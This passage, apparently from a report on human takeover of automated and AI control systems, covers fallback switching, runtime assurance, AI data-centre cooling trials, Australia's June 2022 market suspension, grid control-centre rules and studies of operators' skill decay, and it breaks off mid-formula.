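The comparison depends on the harm each would do until engineers repair the fault. If the repair takes H hours, the software does harm a per hour, the fallback does harm m per hour and the switch itself costs K, then a takeover is worthwhile when

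aH > K + mH.

Suppose a faulty pump scheduler wastes $300 an hour and staff would waste $500 running the pumps themselves. The company should leave the scheduler on during the repair. But if the fault also brings a 2% chance each hour of bursting a main, at a cost of $50,000, the scheduler's expected loss rises by $1,000 to $1,300 an hour. Over a 24-hour repair, switching to staff would then save an average of $19,200, less the cost of switching.

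The number *a* is hardest to estimate when a takeover is most likely, because people who don't understand a fault can't say how bad it might get. Staff who schedule pumps by hand make mistakes too, but the company has records of how much damage those mistakes did. This favours the human fallback when a fault is unexplained and could do serious harm. When the fault is understood and minor, the objection holds and the software should keep running.

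A company can also override only the affected decisions, or tighten the operating limits so that the fault does less damage. It can measure m in advance by giving staff control on some ordinary days and comparing the results, as Luo and colleagues did for the fixed rules.

### Switching without a jolt

Many industrial machines run under a proportional-integral controller, a small program that moves a valve or pump to keep a measurement at its target. Its output is

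u = Kp·e + I,

where e is the error (the gap between target and measurement), Kp is a fixed number that determines how strongly the controller reacts to the error, and I is a running total that builds up while an error persists. The running total lets the controller find the right setting even when the error is small.

Suppose the controller holds a valve 62% open, with Kp·e = 12 and I = 50, while the manual dial beside it is still set to 40%. If an operator switches to manual, the valve moves at once from 62% to 40%. In a water main, a sudden change of that size can send a pressure wave down the pipe.

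Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by making the idle controller track the active one:

1. While the automatic controller is active, the manual setting copies its output. The dial reads 62% when the operator switches over, and the valve stays where it is.
2. The operator then moves the valve gradually, say to 40%.
3. While the operator is in charge, the automatic controller keeps recalculating its running total as I = u_manual − Kp·e. If Kp·e is still 12, then I = 40 − 12 = 28.
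4. When the operator returns the valve to automatic, the output is u = 12 + 28 = 40, the same as the manual setting. The controller moves the valve from there as the error requires.

Without the third step, the integral term (I) would still be 50 and the valve would jump back to 62%. It could jump further if the controller had kept adding up errors it could not correct, a problem engineers call integral windup.

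Operators sometimes need a fast transfer rather than a smooth one. If the software has opened a valve dangerously far, copying its setting prolongs the danger, so an emergency switch should move the valve to a known safe position as fast as the pipes can bear. Even after a smooth transfer, the previous controller's choices can still affect the plant. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after every handover to keep those effects out of the next controller's results. They also had to prevent chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours, so whoever takes over such a plant may have to wait before shutting down chillers that the previous controller started.

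A dispatcher who takes over a schedule causes less disruption by changing the current plan step by step than by starting from scratch. The software therefore has to display that plan, including instructions it has sent that units have not yet carried out.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

A smooth switch also has to happen in time. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a way to determine when to switch. A monitor switches between a complex controller, which performs better but which nobody can prove safe, and a simple one whose behavior engineers have verified. Engineers now use the broader term "runtime assurance" for designs that watch a system as it operates and replace it with a safe backup when necessary.

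The engineers first work out the recoverable region, R. This is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safe limits, whatever disturbances they have allowed for. At each check, the monitor considers the present state x, the complex controller's proposed action u and the time until the next check, Δ. The complex controller may continue only if

Reach(x, u, Δ) ⊆ R,

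where Reach is the set of all states the system could be in by the next check. If even one of them lies outside R, the simple controller takes over now.

In an invented example of this condition, a water tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and must never fall below 200. Customers draw at most 120 cubic metres an hour. The simple controller only starts a standby pump, which takes 30 minutes to start and then supplies 150 cubic metres an hour. The tank could lose 60 cubic metres in those 30 minutes, so the recoverable region is 260 and above. If the monitor checks every ten minutes, the tank could lose another 20 between checks, so the monitor must switch as soon as the tank holds less than 280. If it waited for 260, the tank could be down to 240 by the next check and 180 before the pump started.

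The guarantee holds only if the figures behind it are right. If firefighters raise demand to 180 cubic metres an hour, the standby pump cannot keep up, and no threshold will keep the tank from emptying for long. If the level sensor sticks at 600, the monitor will never switch, which is a good reason to install a separate float switch. The design also does nothing about ordinary bad performance. The complex controller could waste electricity for years without approaching the edge of the recoverable region.

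A slow fallback restricts the software even if nobody ever uses it. If the standby pump took four hours to start, the threshold would rise to 200 + 480 + 20 = 700 cubic metres, and the software could use only the top 30% of the tank to take advantage of cheap electricity. People who need four hours to take over require just as much available time. They are also hard to use as the simple controller, because engineers cannot verify a person the way they verify a short program. It is better to have fixed rules take over first and give people control once the system is stable.

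The monitor needs a rule for switching back as well. If the complex controller resumed at 281 cubic metres, control could pass back and forth all night. The company might require 400 cubic metres and a supervisor's approval.

Simplex does not suit every allocation system. A public budget tool has no physical reading to monitor, such as a tank level, and by the time anyone can measure the harm from a wrong decision, the applicant has already gone without help. With these tools, protection has to come from people with the power to correct a decision before it takes effect.

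### Google's cooling control

The system that manages cooling in Google's data centres is the best-known AI system designed to hand control back. At first, the software only gave advice. Staff turned its recommendations on and off during a test at a working data centre, and Google (2016) reported that following them cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Some neural networks, a kind of machine learning, predicted how efficient the building would be under different settings. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits.

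*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains why the company moved from software that recommended actions to software that controlled the cooling directly. Operators had learned some useful practices from the first version, but they found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Every five minutes, the second version read thousands of sensors, discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and sent its choice to the data centre, where a local controller checked it against the controller's own limits.

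Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the building's ordinary rules would take over. If the software broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao list a smooth transfer, meant to prevent sudden changes, among eight safety mechanisms, but they do not describe how it worked. They also do not say how often operators left AI control or what happened to temperatures when they did. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can build an exit into a profitable system, but weak evidence of how well the exit worked.

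It also illustrates how taking back control means giving up more as an AI system improves. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than before AI control when the second stage began, and about 30% better nine months later. If the ordinary rules still performed as they always had, going back to them would have raised the energy needed for each unit of cooling by about 14% at the start and 43% at the end, roughly three times as much.

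The trials with Trane followed the same approach and left a fuller record of how control was switched. Fixed rules controlled the building by default. The AI could send settings, but the building accepted them only after an operator turned on a switch. The AI lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or failed to produce an action, and either company could remove it by hand. Only a person could put it back. This arrangement is easy to copy, and it prevents an intermittent fault from repeatedly putting the AI back in control while nobody is watching.

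A Simplex monitor acts while the backup can still prevent a breach. Both of these designs reacted after the software had broken a limit, so neither is a full Simplex architecture. Reacting late may be acceptable when an office gets slightly warm, and Luo and colleagues say that small violations of some limits were allowed, but it would not be acceptable for a chlorine dose. Operators have to choose thresholds that suit the possible harm, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners abroad, also advises.

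Later results are positive but smaller than Google's 40%. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that software controlling the airflow in a pilot region cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% at another working data centre, and notes that critics faulted Google's figure for a lack of peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

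There is still little evidence from long-term use, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that it has not kept pace with the algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane work as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one Google used. For a company deciding whether to keep its old controls, the relevant saving is the one measured at its own site, with the fallback properly tuned.

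### Operating limits, expiring permissions and staged authority

A good way to switch back is less urgent if the software cannot do much harm before anyone uses it. Operating limits are the first protection, and they work best when a separate controller enforces them, as in Google's data centres. These limits are hard to write. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on what the AI could do and 24 on the conditions that could result. Building managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. The team found others that were too tight by comparing the AI's choices with those of the fixed rules, which sometimes called for sensible actions that the AI was forbidden to take.

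The software could guarantee only the limits on its own actions. Whether the water would stay cold enough depended on weather and demand, so the AI had to predict it. Ten neural networks made separate predictions, and the AI rejected an action if

μ + σ > u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the ten (their standard deviation) and u is the upper limit. The more the networks disagreed, the more cautious the AI became. But ten networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, so limits of this kind need a fallback behind them.

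Permissions can also be set to expire unless somebody renews them. Under most contracts and settings, an allocation system instead keeps its authority until somebody takes it away, even if nobody is paying attention. A water company might let its software set pumps automatically for 90 days. To renew the permission, a named manager has to confirm that staff have run the pumps by hand during that time and that the records are complete. If nobody renews it, the software goes back to only giving advice. The local controller should store the expiry date, so that a faulty AI cannot extend its own authority.

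The lapse needs planning because it causes a takeover even if nothing is wrong. The company should schedule it for a weekday morning with a full shift present, give two weeks' warning, and let the shift supervisor postpone it for a day if there is a storm. A much shorter time limit protects against a broken connection. The software must send a signal every few seconds or minutes, and the fallback starts if the signal stops.

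An expiry date on a permission works as a check only if the organisation could cope with letting the permission lapse. In the earlier example, the company without upkeep would have to spend $4 million to take back control, so its managers would sign every renewal whatever the evidence, while the company with upkeep could refuse one. A regulator could learn a good deal by asking an operator when it last let a permission lapse.

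It is safest to limit an AI system's authority at the start. When Google went from taking its software's advice to giving it direct control, it kept the software within a narrow range at first and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. An operator can also give the system control of more equipment in stages. At one large commercial data centre in China, the operator first let an AI system run four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each of two rooms, then six, then all of them. While some units stayed on their ordinary controllers, the operator could compare the two methods in the same room, and a failure of the AI would have left those units unaffected.

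Before each increase, the operator has to judge how much a clean record proves. If software gets through n independent storms without a failure, its true failure rate per storm could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After thirty clean storms, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%. Ninety days of fine weather provide almost no evidence of how the software handles storms. The Trane trials ran between the hottest and coldest parts of the year, so they covered a useful range of conditions but not the extremes.

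Operators can tie an AI system's authority to conditions as well as dates. For example, a waterworks could let its software set chemical doses automatically when the river is as clear as it was during the trial, but require an operator's approval when the water is muddier than anything the software has handled. The operators would then keep some practice at the difficult cases. The waterworks could extend the software's authority to muddy water after staff had compared its proposed doses with their own during enough storms.

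## Leaving enough time for people to step in

Available time starts to run out when an allocation system stops, which may be well before anybody decides to take over. The full test for a safe takeover is therefore

d + T < A,

where d is the delay between the software's failure and the decision to take over, T is the takeover time and A is the available time.

The delay before operators notice a failure is easy to forget. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), from the body that writes reliability standards for North America's grids, describes Canadian control rooms where badly configured alarms kept operators from noticing for some time that their software had failed. A company should measure T on a night shift and calculate A for a day of heavy demand, because a test that uses averages will miss the days when people have the least time to step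 in.

### A water tank

Suppose a town's tank holds 6,000 cubic metres of usable water and customers draw 500 an hour. If the pumps stop when the tank is full, the town has 6,000 ÷ 500 = 12 hours of water, and staff who need four hours to take over have plenty of time. Now suppose an optimiser saves money by keeping the tank a quarter full and pumping only when electricity is cheap. If the pumps stop then, the 1,500 cubic metres in the tank will last three hours, and the town will run out of water at least an hour before the staff can take over.

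People in the town now have nine fewer hours to step in. Managers could easily miss this change because the electricity bill falls, the taps still run, and the staff are as skilled as before.

An operating limit can protect that time. If staff need an hour to notice the failure and four more to take over, the tank must hold at least 5 × 500 = 2,500 cubic metres. On a hot day, when customers draw 700 cubic metres an hour, it must hold at least 3,500. Somebody has to write that minimum into the optimiser, because a program that minimises only the electricity bill will drain the tank as far as it is allowed.

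### A power grid

A grid stores very little energy compared with the amount that flows through it. When a power station fails, the remaining generators make up the missing power from the energy of their own rotation. They slow down as a result, and the grid's frequency falls with their speed. At first it falls at the rate

df/dt = f₀·ΔP / (2·H·S).

- df/dt is the fall in frequency, f, in hertz per second.
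- f₀ is the normal frequency, here 50 hertz.
- ΔP is the power lost, in megawatts (MW).
- S is the combined rating of the generators still running, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt.
- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which those generators could supply their full rating from their rotation alone.

The 2 comes from the fact that a generator's rotational energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a generator that slows by 1% releases about 2% of that energy.

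If a grid with S = 30,000 MVA and H = 4 seconds loses 1,000 MW, its frequency falls by 50 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.21 hertz a second. If nothing slowed the fall, protective relays set to start disconnecting customers at 49 hertz would act in less than five seconds. People cannot take over that quickly, so the fallback must be automatic, like the backup controllers described earlier. For example, a battery that measures the frequency itself can respond without instructions from the control room.

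People can handle slower tasks on the same grid, such as deciding which power stations to start for the evening peak, which can take hours. A company therefore has to apply the time test separately to each entry in its register of delegated decisions.

### Tight coupling and the dispute over it

The grid's frequency is an extreme case of tight coupling. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the term well known in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which was prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In Perrow's sense, a tightly coupled system has little spare stock and little room for delay, must carry out its steps in a fixed order, and has few substitutes beyond those its designers built in. Perrow also rated systems by their complexity, meaning how readily their parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and cannot quickly understand.

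Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. Small failures will combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone understands what is happening. In Perrow's view, better management cannot fully solve this, because tight coupling requires strict central procedures while complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise.

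Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting the person who knew most take charge in an emergency. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons and found a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's view better. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained that Perrow had never defined coupling or complexity precisely enough for anyone to measure them.

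A water company can plan a takeover without settling this dispute. It needs only Perrow's point about slack and time, and it can measure its slack by how many hours its water will last. The Berkeley researchers' remedies mostly shorten the time a takeover needs, while slack lengthens the time available, so a company can use both. But no amount of training will let a person respond to a falling grid frequency in under five seconds.

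### Australia's electricity market in June 2022

In June 2022 the staff of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) took over much of the slower work of running the National Electricity Market, which covers five regions in the east and south of Australia. The market's dispatch engine is an optimisation program, not machine learning. Every five minutes it uses generators' offers to calculate prices and the cheapest way to meet demand within the network's limits.

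AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022) traces the trouble to expensive fuel, power stations out of service, weak output from wind and solar farms, and high winter demand. The market's rules capped a region's prices at A$300 per megawatt-hour once its prices over seven days added up to more than a threshold. Queensland crossed the threshold on 12 June, and New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia followed the next day. With fuel so expensive and prices capped, generators offered less power.

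AEMO used its power to order generators to run. Control-room staff worked out the orders largely by hand and entered them into the engine as extra constraints. Some of these conflicted with others, so in many five-minute intervals the engine could not find a schedule that satisfied them all. Staff normally have to resolve such a conflict by hand in one or two intervals a year. Now there were about 200 in three days, too many for them to resolve. AEMO (2022) told the industry that, at the worst times, up to half of all intervals needed manual work.

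AEMO suspended the market in every region at about 2 p.m. on 15 June and lifted the suspension at 2 p.m. on 24 June. For most of those nine days, it took prices from a schedule it had published in advance, a fallback made of simple fixed rules.

The fallback for dispatch was less ready. The dispatch engine kept running, but people decided which power stations would run and used it mainly to carry out their decisions. Staff contacted generators every day to ask how much fuel they had, since a coal plant that ran harder one day might have to run less the next. A scheduling team then planned the next 24 hours and tried to tell generators by early afternoon whether to expect orders the following day. AEMO issued 483 notices connected with its orders, 110 of them on 17 June. On the busiest day, the orders covered almost 5,000 MW.

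Staff also had trouble making the engine follow their plan. They entered limits for individual generating units, but the engine overrode these when a line was overloaded or reserves ran short. From about 16 June they mostly used a different constraint, which holds a unit at its last measured output and was intended for units that fail to follow instructions. Any organisation that plans to keep its software running while staff take control should find out beforehand how to make it follow a manual schedule.

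No customers were cut off against their will, though AEMO says the mainland came very close to this several times. Without its orders and other measures, AEMO expected shortfalls of up to about a third of peak winter demand. The orders took time to work. On 13 June, the flow of power into Queensland exceeded its secure limit for about an hour while the generators AEMO called on raised their output.

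The staff coped partly because they stopped trying to make a new plan every five minutes and planned a day ahead instead. Automatic equipment still corrected the frequency from second to second, and AEMO found that the frequency stayed within the required standard despite a long dip on 17 June.

AEMO returned control to the engine in stages. It first ran the engine's pricing alongside the fixed schedule for 24 hours. At 4 a.m. on 23 June it let the engine set prices again but kept the suspension in place for more than a day while it watched the results. This caution was justified, since that morning the software published zero prices for the services that keep frequency steady because it could not handle normal pricing during a suspension. AEMO fixed the fault the same day but found no legal basis for correcting the first four hours of prices.

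The episode led to about A$231 million in compensation and contract payments.

| Payment | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Costs that the fixed prices did not cover during the suspension | 94.8 |
| Emergency reserves, from customers paid to use less power | 82.3 |
| Costs that the price cap did not cover before the suspension | 35.7 |
| Orders to generators and pumped-hydro plants | 18.4 |
| Total | 231.2 |

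AEMO's *June 2022 NEM Events* (2023) gives the amounts for the suspension and the emergency reserves, and its *NEM Event 10 to 23 June 2022 Supplementary Directions Report* (2023) gives the amount for orders. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) settled the last price-cap claims in 2024, nearly doubling that part of the bill from an interim A$18.1 million. Electricity retailers paid most of the total.

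Only part of this total is a cost of the takeover, because much of it paid for expensive fuel that generators would have had to burn anyway, and the price-cap payments relate to days before the suspension. But the total also leaves out AEMO's staff time and any extra cost from schedules that weren't the cheapest possible. The case is therefore better evidence of how much work a takeover involves than of how much it costs.

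### Losing a control centre

North American grid operators have to plan for their main control centre to stop working. NERC's standard EOP-008, *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, allows them at most two hours after losing the main centre to get its backup fully running. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the current version in 2018.

The main centre and the backup must not depend on each other. Every year the operator must measure how long it takes to move to the backup and run on it for at least two continuous hours. Skipping the test, or running on the backup for less than half an hour, counts as a severe violation. The operator must also plan how it will manage risks to the grid during the move.

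That part of the plan matters because most of the software outages NERC records end in less than two hours. Operators reported 220 from 2018 to 2020, with a median length of about an hour. None led to a loss of power stations, transmission lines or supply to customers. For 2020 to 2024, NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports an average of 77 minutes and 231 outages of more than half an hour. An operator that took the full two hours to move would often have its main software back before the backup was ready.

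These figures describe only serious outages, since NERC's analysis leaves out any shorter than 30 minutes. Reports fell between 2018 and 2020 partly because a revised rule in 2019 made it clear that operators had to report only complete losses of monitoring or control. NERC puts the software's availability at 99.992%, or about 42 minutes of outage a year, so operators get very little practice at working without it.

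Software faults were the most common cause of the outages, and a second control centre may not help with those. EOP-008 does not require the backup to run different software, so the same bug could disable both. The connection between centres can also fail, as it did in 2024, when some operators working in one centre with software that ran in another could no longer see or control their grid. NERC lists an expired software licence as one of the causes.

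The harder case is a grid with no control-room software at all. FERC and NERC (2017) found that the utilities they examined could restart the grid after a blackout without this software, but more slowly. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), from a forum of transmission companies, calls operating without the software a "spare tire" approach and identifies 11 capabilities that operators would need. A list like this is a useful start for any company that has never considered what its staff would need if it failed.

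### What extra time costs

An organisation has four main ways to give people more time to step in, and each somewhat reduces the efficiency that software was meant to provide.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| More stock | The service lasts longer on what it has stored | Freedom to buy or produce only when prices are low |
| Spare capacity | Other equipment fills the gap while people take over | Money spent on equipment that is often idle |
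| Separable areas | A failure stays local, and staff take over one area at a time | Sharing of cheap supplies and reserves |
| Slower decision cycles | Staff have fewer decisions to make each hour | Quick response to changes in demand or price |

The cost of holding extra stock is the easiest to estimate. Suppose the water company raises the minimum level in its tank from 1,500 to 2,500 cubic metres. Pumping a cubic metre uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours, and electricity costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour at expensive times. If the optimiser would otherwise have used that extra 1,000 cubic metres every day to avoid pumping at those times, the higher minimum costs 1,000 × 0.4 × $0.10 = $40 a day, or $14,600 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that people will have to take over, the reserve is worth keeping if it would prevent more than $146,000 of harm per takeover. Two hours without water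 could easily do that much harm to a town with a hospital.

The company can lower this cost by linking the minimum to its staff rota. If staff can take over in one hour during the day but need four at night, the tank needs the larger reserve only at night, when the company often fills it anyway because electricity is cheap. The company should still limit how much water it stores, because chlorine fades in water that stands too long.

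Spare capacity suits services that cannot store much. NERC reports that large batteries in western North America have helped support grid frequency after big losses of generation. But spare capacity may not be available in an emergency. On 21 June 2022, generators in Australia kept between 6,000 and 11,000 MW of technically available capacity off the market, and the market operator, AEMO, could use it only because it had the legal power to order the generators to run. Breakdowns also reduce spare capacity. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's latest assessment, reports that the forced outage rate of conventional power stations rose to 9.2% in 2025, from the usual 7–8%.

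Dividing a network makes a takeover smaller but requires more reserves. If four separate areas each need 200 MW of reserve to cover unexpected swings in demand, they need 800 MW in total. Connecting them reduces this to about 400 MW if their swings are independent, because some of the swings cancel out and the total grows with the square root of the number of areas. It is often better to run the areas together on ordinary days and keep the means to separate them, although each area still needs enough local supply to manage alone.

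The software has to be separable too, because dividing pipes or power lines does not fully separate them if one optimiser still runs them all. Tasmania is connected to the Australian mainland only by an undersea cable, and the price cap did not apply there in June 2022. AEMO still suspended Tasmania's market along with the others, because the same calculations determined its prices and conflicts between constraints could have affected them as well.

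Slower decision cycles have the fewest drawbacks if the organisation uses them only when staff take over from the software. A person who needs 20 minutes to check and change a schedule can manage one an hour, but not the 12 an hour that a five-minute cycle would require. The software can keep its fast cycle on normal days if staff have a slower procedure ready. Each time it runs, it should also save a workable plan for the next several hours, so that staff who suddenly have to take over can follow that plan while they prepare their own. Neither measure helps when conditions change within minutes. For example, if a storm muddies a river, the waterworks has to adjust the chemical dose quickly, even if its staff would like more time to review it.

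Public budgets give people more time to step in than water or electricity systems do, because an agency can often keep paying people what they received last month. Some of those payments will be too high or too low, and correcting them later takes work, but most people keep their support while officials prepare to make decisions again. New applicants have no earlier payment to continue, so the agency needs to set a provisional amount for them in advance.

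## Keeping people able to do the work

Extra time helps only if someone on shift still knows how to do the work, and often no one does. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. By then something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had almost no practice. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

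### What people lose

Bainbridge described three losses, which happen at different speeds and need different remedies. One is manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching an automatic system, the experienced operator may overshoot too. At a waterworks, someone who hasn't set a chemical dose for two years might add too much and then be unable to tell whether the bad readings come from another change in the river or from the last dose.

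Operators also lose their knowledge of how the system behaves, such as which tank fills slowly when its neighbour is full, and they need it in situations that no manual covers. According to Bainbridge, people develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom lessons do little good without practical exercises. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

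Operators lose awareness of the system's present state much faster than they lose skill, because that awareness depends on what they have been doing for the last few hours. People who control a plant by hand keep in mind what they expect to happen next and what they have decided to do about it. Bainbridge noted that such operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Somebody who takes over suddenly from software has to build it during the emergency, so a company should include those minutes in its estimate of takeover time, even if its staff practised last week.

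Watching the software does not prevent these losses. Experiments on attention show that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A pump optimiser might run its pumps harder and harder to make up for a leak, and the pressure would look normal until the pumps had no capacity left.

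Limiting the software to advice is not enough either. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice at working them out. A planner who approves a pump schedule every 30 minutes keeps the authority to reject it but may lose the ability to write a better one.

New staff may never learn the work. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly argues that junior staff learn through narrow, repetitive tasks, which organisations are likely to hand to AI first.

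Turnover alone can greatly reduce a company's ability to work by hand, even if experienced staff forget nothing. Suppose everyone in a control room learned to work by hand before the software arrived, 10% of the staff leave each year, and their replacements learn only the software. After ten years, only 35% of the staff (0.9¹⁰) will have done the work by hand. If the company assigns people to three-person shifts at random, more than a quarter of its shifts will have nobody who has. A manager can fix this for a few years by putting an experienced person on every shift. The problem comes sooner if an employer cuts its experienced staff, as Canada's government did before it launched its Phoenix pay system.

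### How fast unused skills fade

Most of the evidence comes from studies that teach people a task, leave them without practice and then test them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 such results, covering 8,719 people. The average drop in scores was 0.95 standard deviations, so after a break the typical person scored worse than roughly 83% of the group had scored right after training.

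| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

In these figures, people who had gone one to three months without practice had lost less skill than people who had gone a week, probably because the studies in each group used different tasks. About half of the results concern breaks of a week or less, and 88% come from laboratories. The review is good evidence that unused skills fade, but a company can't use it to predict how much its staff will forget over a given period.

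The loss may be smaller at work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from research relevant to organisations and found an average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relationship between the length of the break and the amount forgotten.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is much larger, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It found that after about 6.5 months without practice, people had lost half the accuracy they had gained from training, and after about 13 months, half the speed. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral thesis based on nearly the same data, estimated that the whole gain disappears in one to two and a half years. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying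 in them.

Arthur and colleagues also found a larger average loss on accuracy (1.00) than on speed (0.32). An operator who is out of practice may finish a manual schedule almost as fast as ever but make more mistakes. A company that only timed its staff when testing them would miss this.

People also seem to lose more of their skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. This is bad news for control rooms, where most of the work is planning and diagnosis. The 2025 review cannot settle the question because it includes only skills with a physical component, which by Tatel's definition excludes reciting a procedure correctly.

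*The enrichment paradox* reports that airline pilots kept their physical flying skills while their thinking skills declined. But one of the two papers it cites for this is subtitled "flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots", which suggests that some physical skills decline too.

### When AI does part of the work

In the studies above, people stopped practising. Two more recent studies looked at people who had worked with AI help. *The enrichment paradox* cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths called adenomas in the bowel. After 12 weeks of exposure to AI help, their detection rate in examinations without it was 21% lower than before.

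This study is the closer parallel to a control room, because it followed experts doing their ordinary jobs and the decline took only about three months. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, contributed to the decline.

The other study was a field experiment with a control group. As Heydari recounts, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some school students an ordinary GPT-4 chat program. These students did better than the control group while they had the program and worse when they later had to work without it. *The enrichment paradox* puts the later deficit at 17%, after four 90-minute sessions. Other students used a tutoring version of the same model, with guidance informed by teachers, which largely prevented the loss.

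So the way software gives help can matter as much as whether it gives any. A pump scheduler could prompt the planner to enter a rough plan before it displays its own. But the students were learning a new skill, and the same design might not work as well for a planner trying to keep an old one.

Heydari also points out that tests that take the AI away measure what people can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. A company that wants to know how much skill its staff have lost by using the software should leave one team or site on the old method for a while and compare it with the rest.

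### What carries over to dispatchers, planners and assessors

None of the studies described here measured the skills of dispatchers, pump planners or benefit assessors before and after an allocation system took over their work. These workers' skills might fade more slowly than those in the reviews, because many of the reviewed studies tested people who had only just learned a task, while a dispatcher may have 20 years of experience. Arthur and colleagues report that earlier reviews found "overlearning", or continuing to practise after getting a task right, to be the best protection against forgetting. Their own data could hardly test this, because 83% of the results included no information about overlearning.

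On the other hand, these jobs consist mostly of thinking, and the system changes while staff are out of practice. A planner who remembers everything about the network of five years ago will still get some things wrong if the company has since added a reservoir.

The ability that matters most differs between the jobs. A grid dispatcher may have only minutes, so knowing the grid's current state matters most, and the reviews of skill decay barely cover that. A pump planner often has hours and can look things up, so knowledge of the network matters more than speed. A benefit assessor who still interviews applicants keeps that skill but may lose the judgement to decide how much help a person should get. That judgement is also the hardest of these abilities to test, because experts can disagree about the right answer. An agency could have two assessors independently set a budget for the same person,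 and track whether the gap between such paired budgets grows over the years.

### Models in which skill and delegation feed on each other

Skill decay becomes more dangerous if it causes people to delegate more. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe this loop with a pair of equations. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, the equations are

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

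dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

- s is the worker's skill, from 0 to 1.
- p is the share of tasks that the worker delegates to AI.
- a is the AI's skill, on the same scale as the worker's.
- Δ sets how fast unused skill fades.
- κ sets how fast the worker's habits change.

The first equation gives the change in skill. Inside the square brackets, (1 − p)(1 − s) is what the worker learns from the tasks they still do, and Δps is what they forget because of the tasks they don't. The second equation gives the change in delegation, which increases whenever the AI's error, (1 − a)², is smaller than the worker's, (1 − s)². More delegation leaves the worker less practice, so their skill falls, the AI looks even better by comparison, and they delegate still more.

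If the share of delegated work stays fixed, skill settles at a single level,

s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp).

With Δ = 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, a worker who delegates 20% of the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, one who delegates half with 0.33, and one who delegates 80% with 0.11.

If delegation responds to performance, the worker moves towards one of two extremes, either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation. Which one depends on where the worker starts. A worker exactly as skilled as the AI becomes dependent if they delegate more than

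(1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa)

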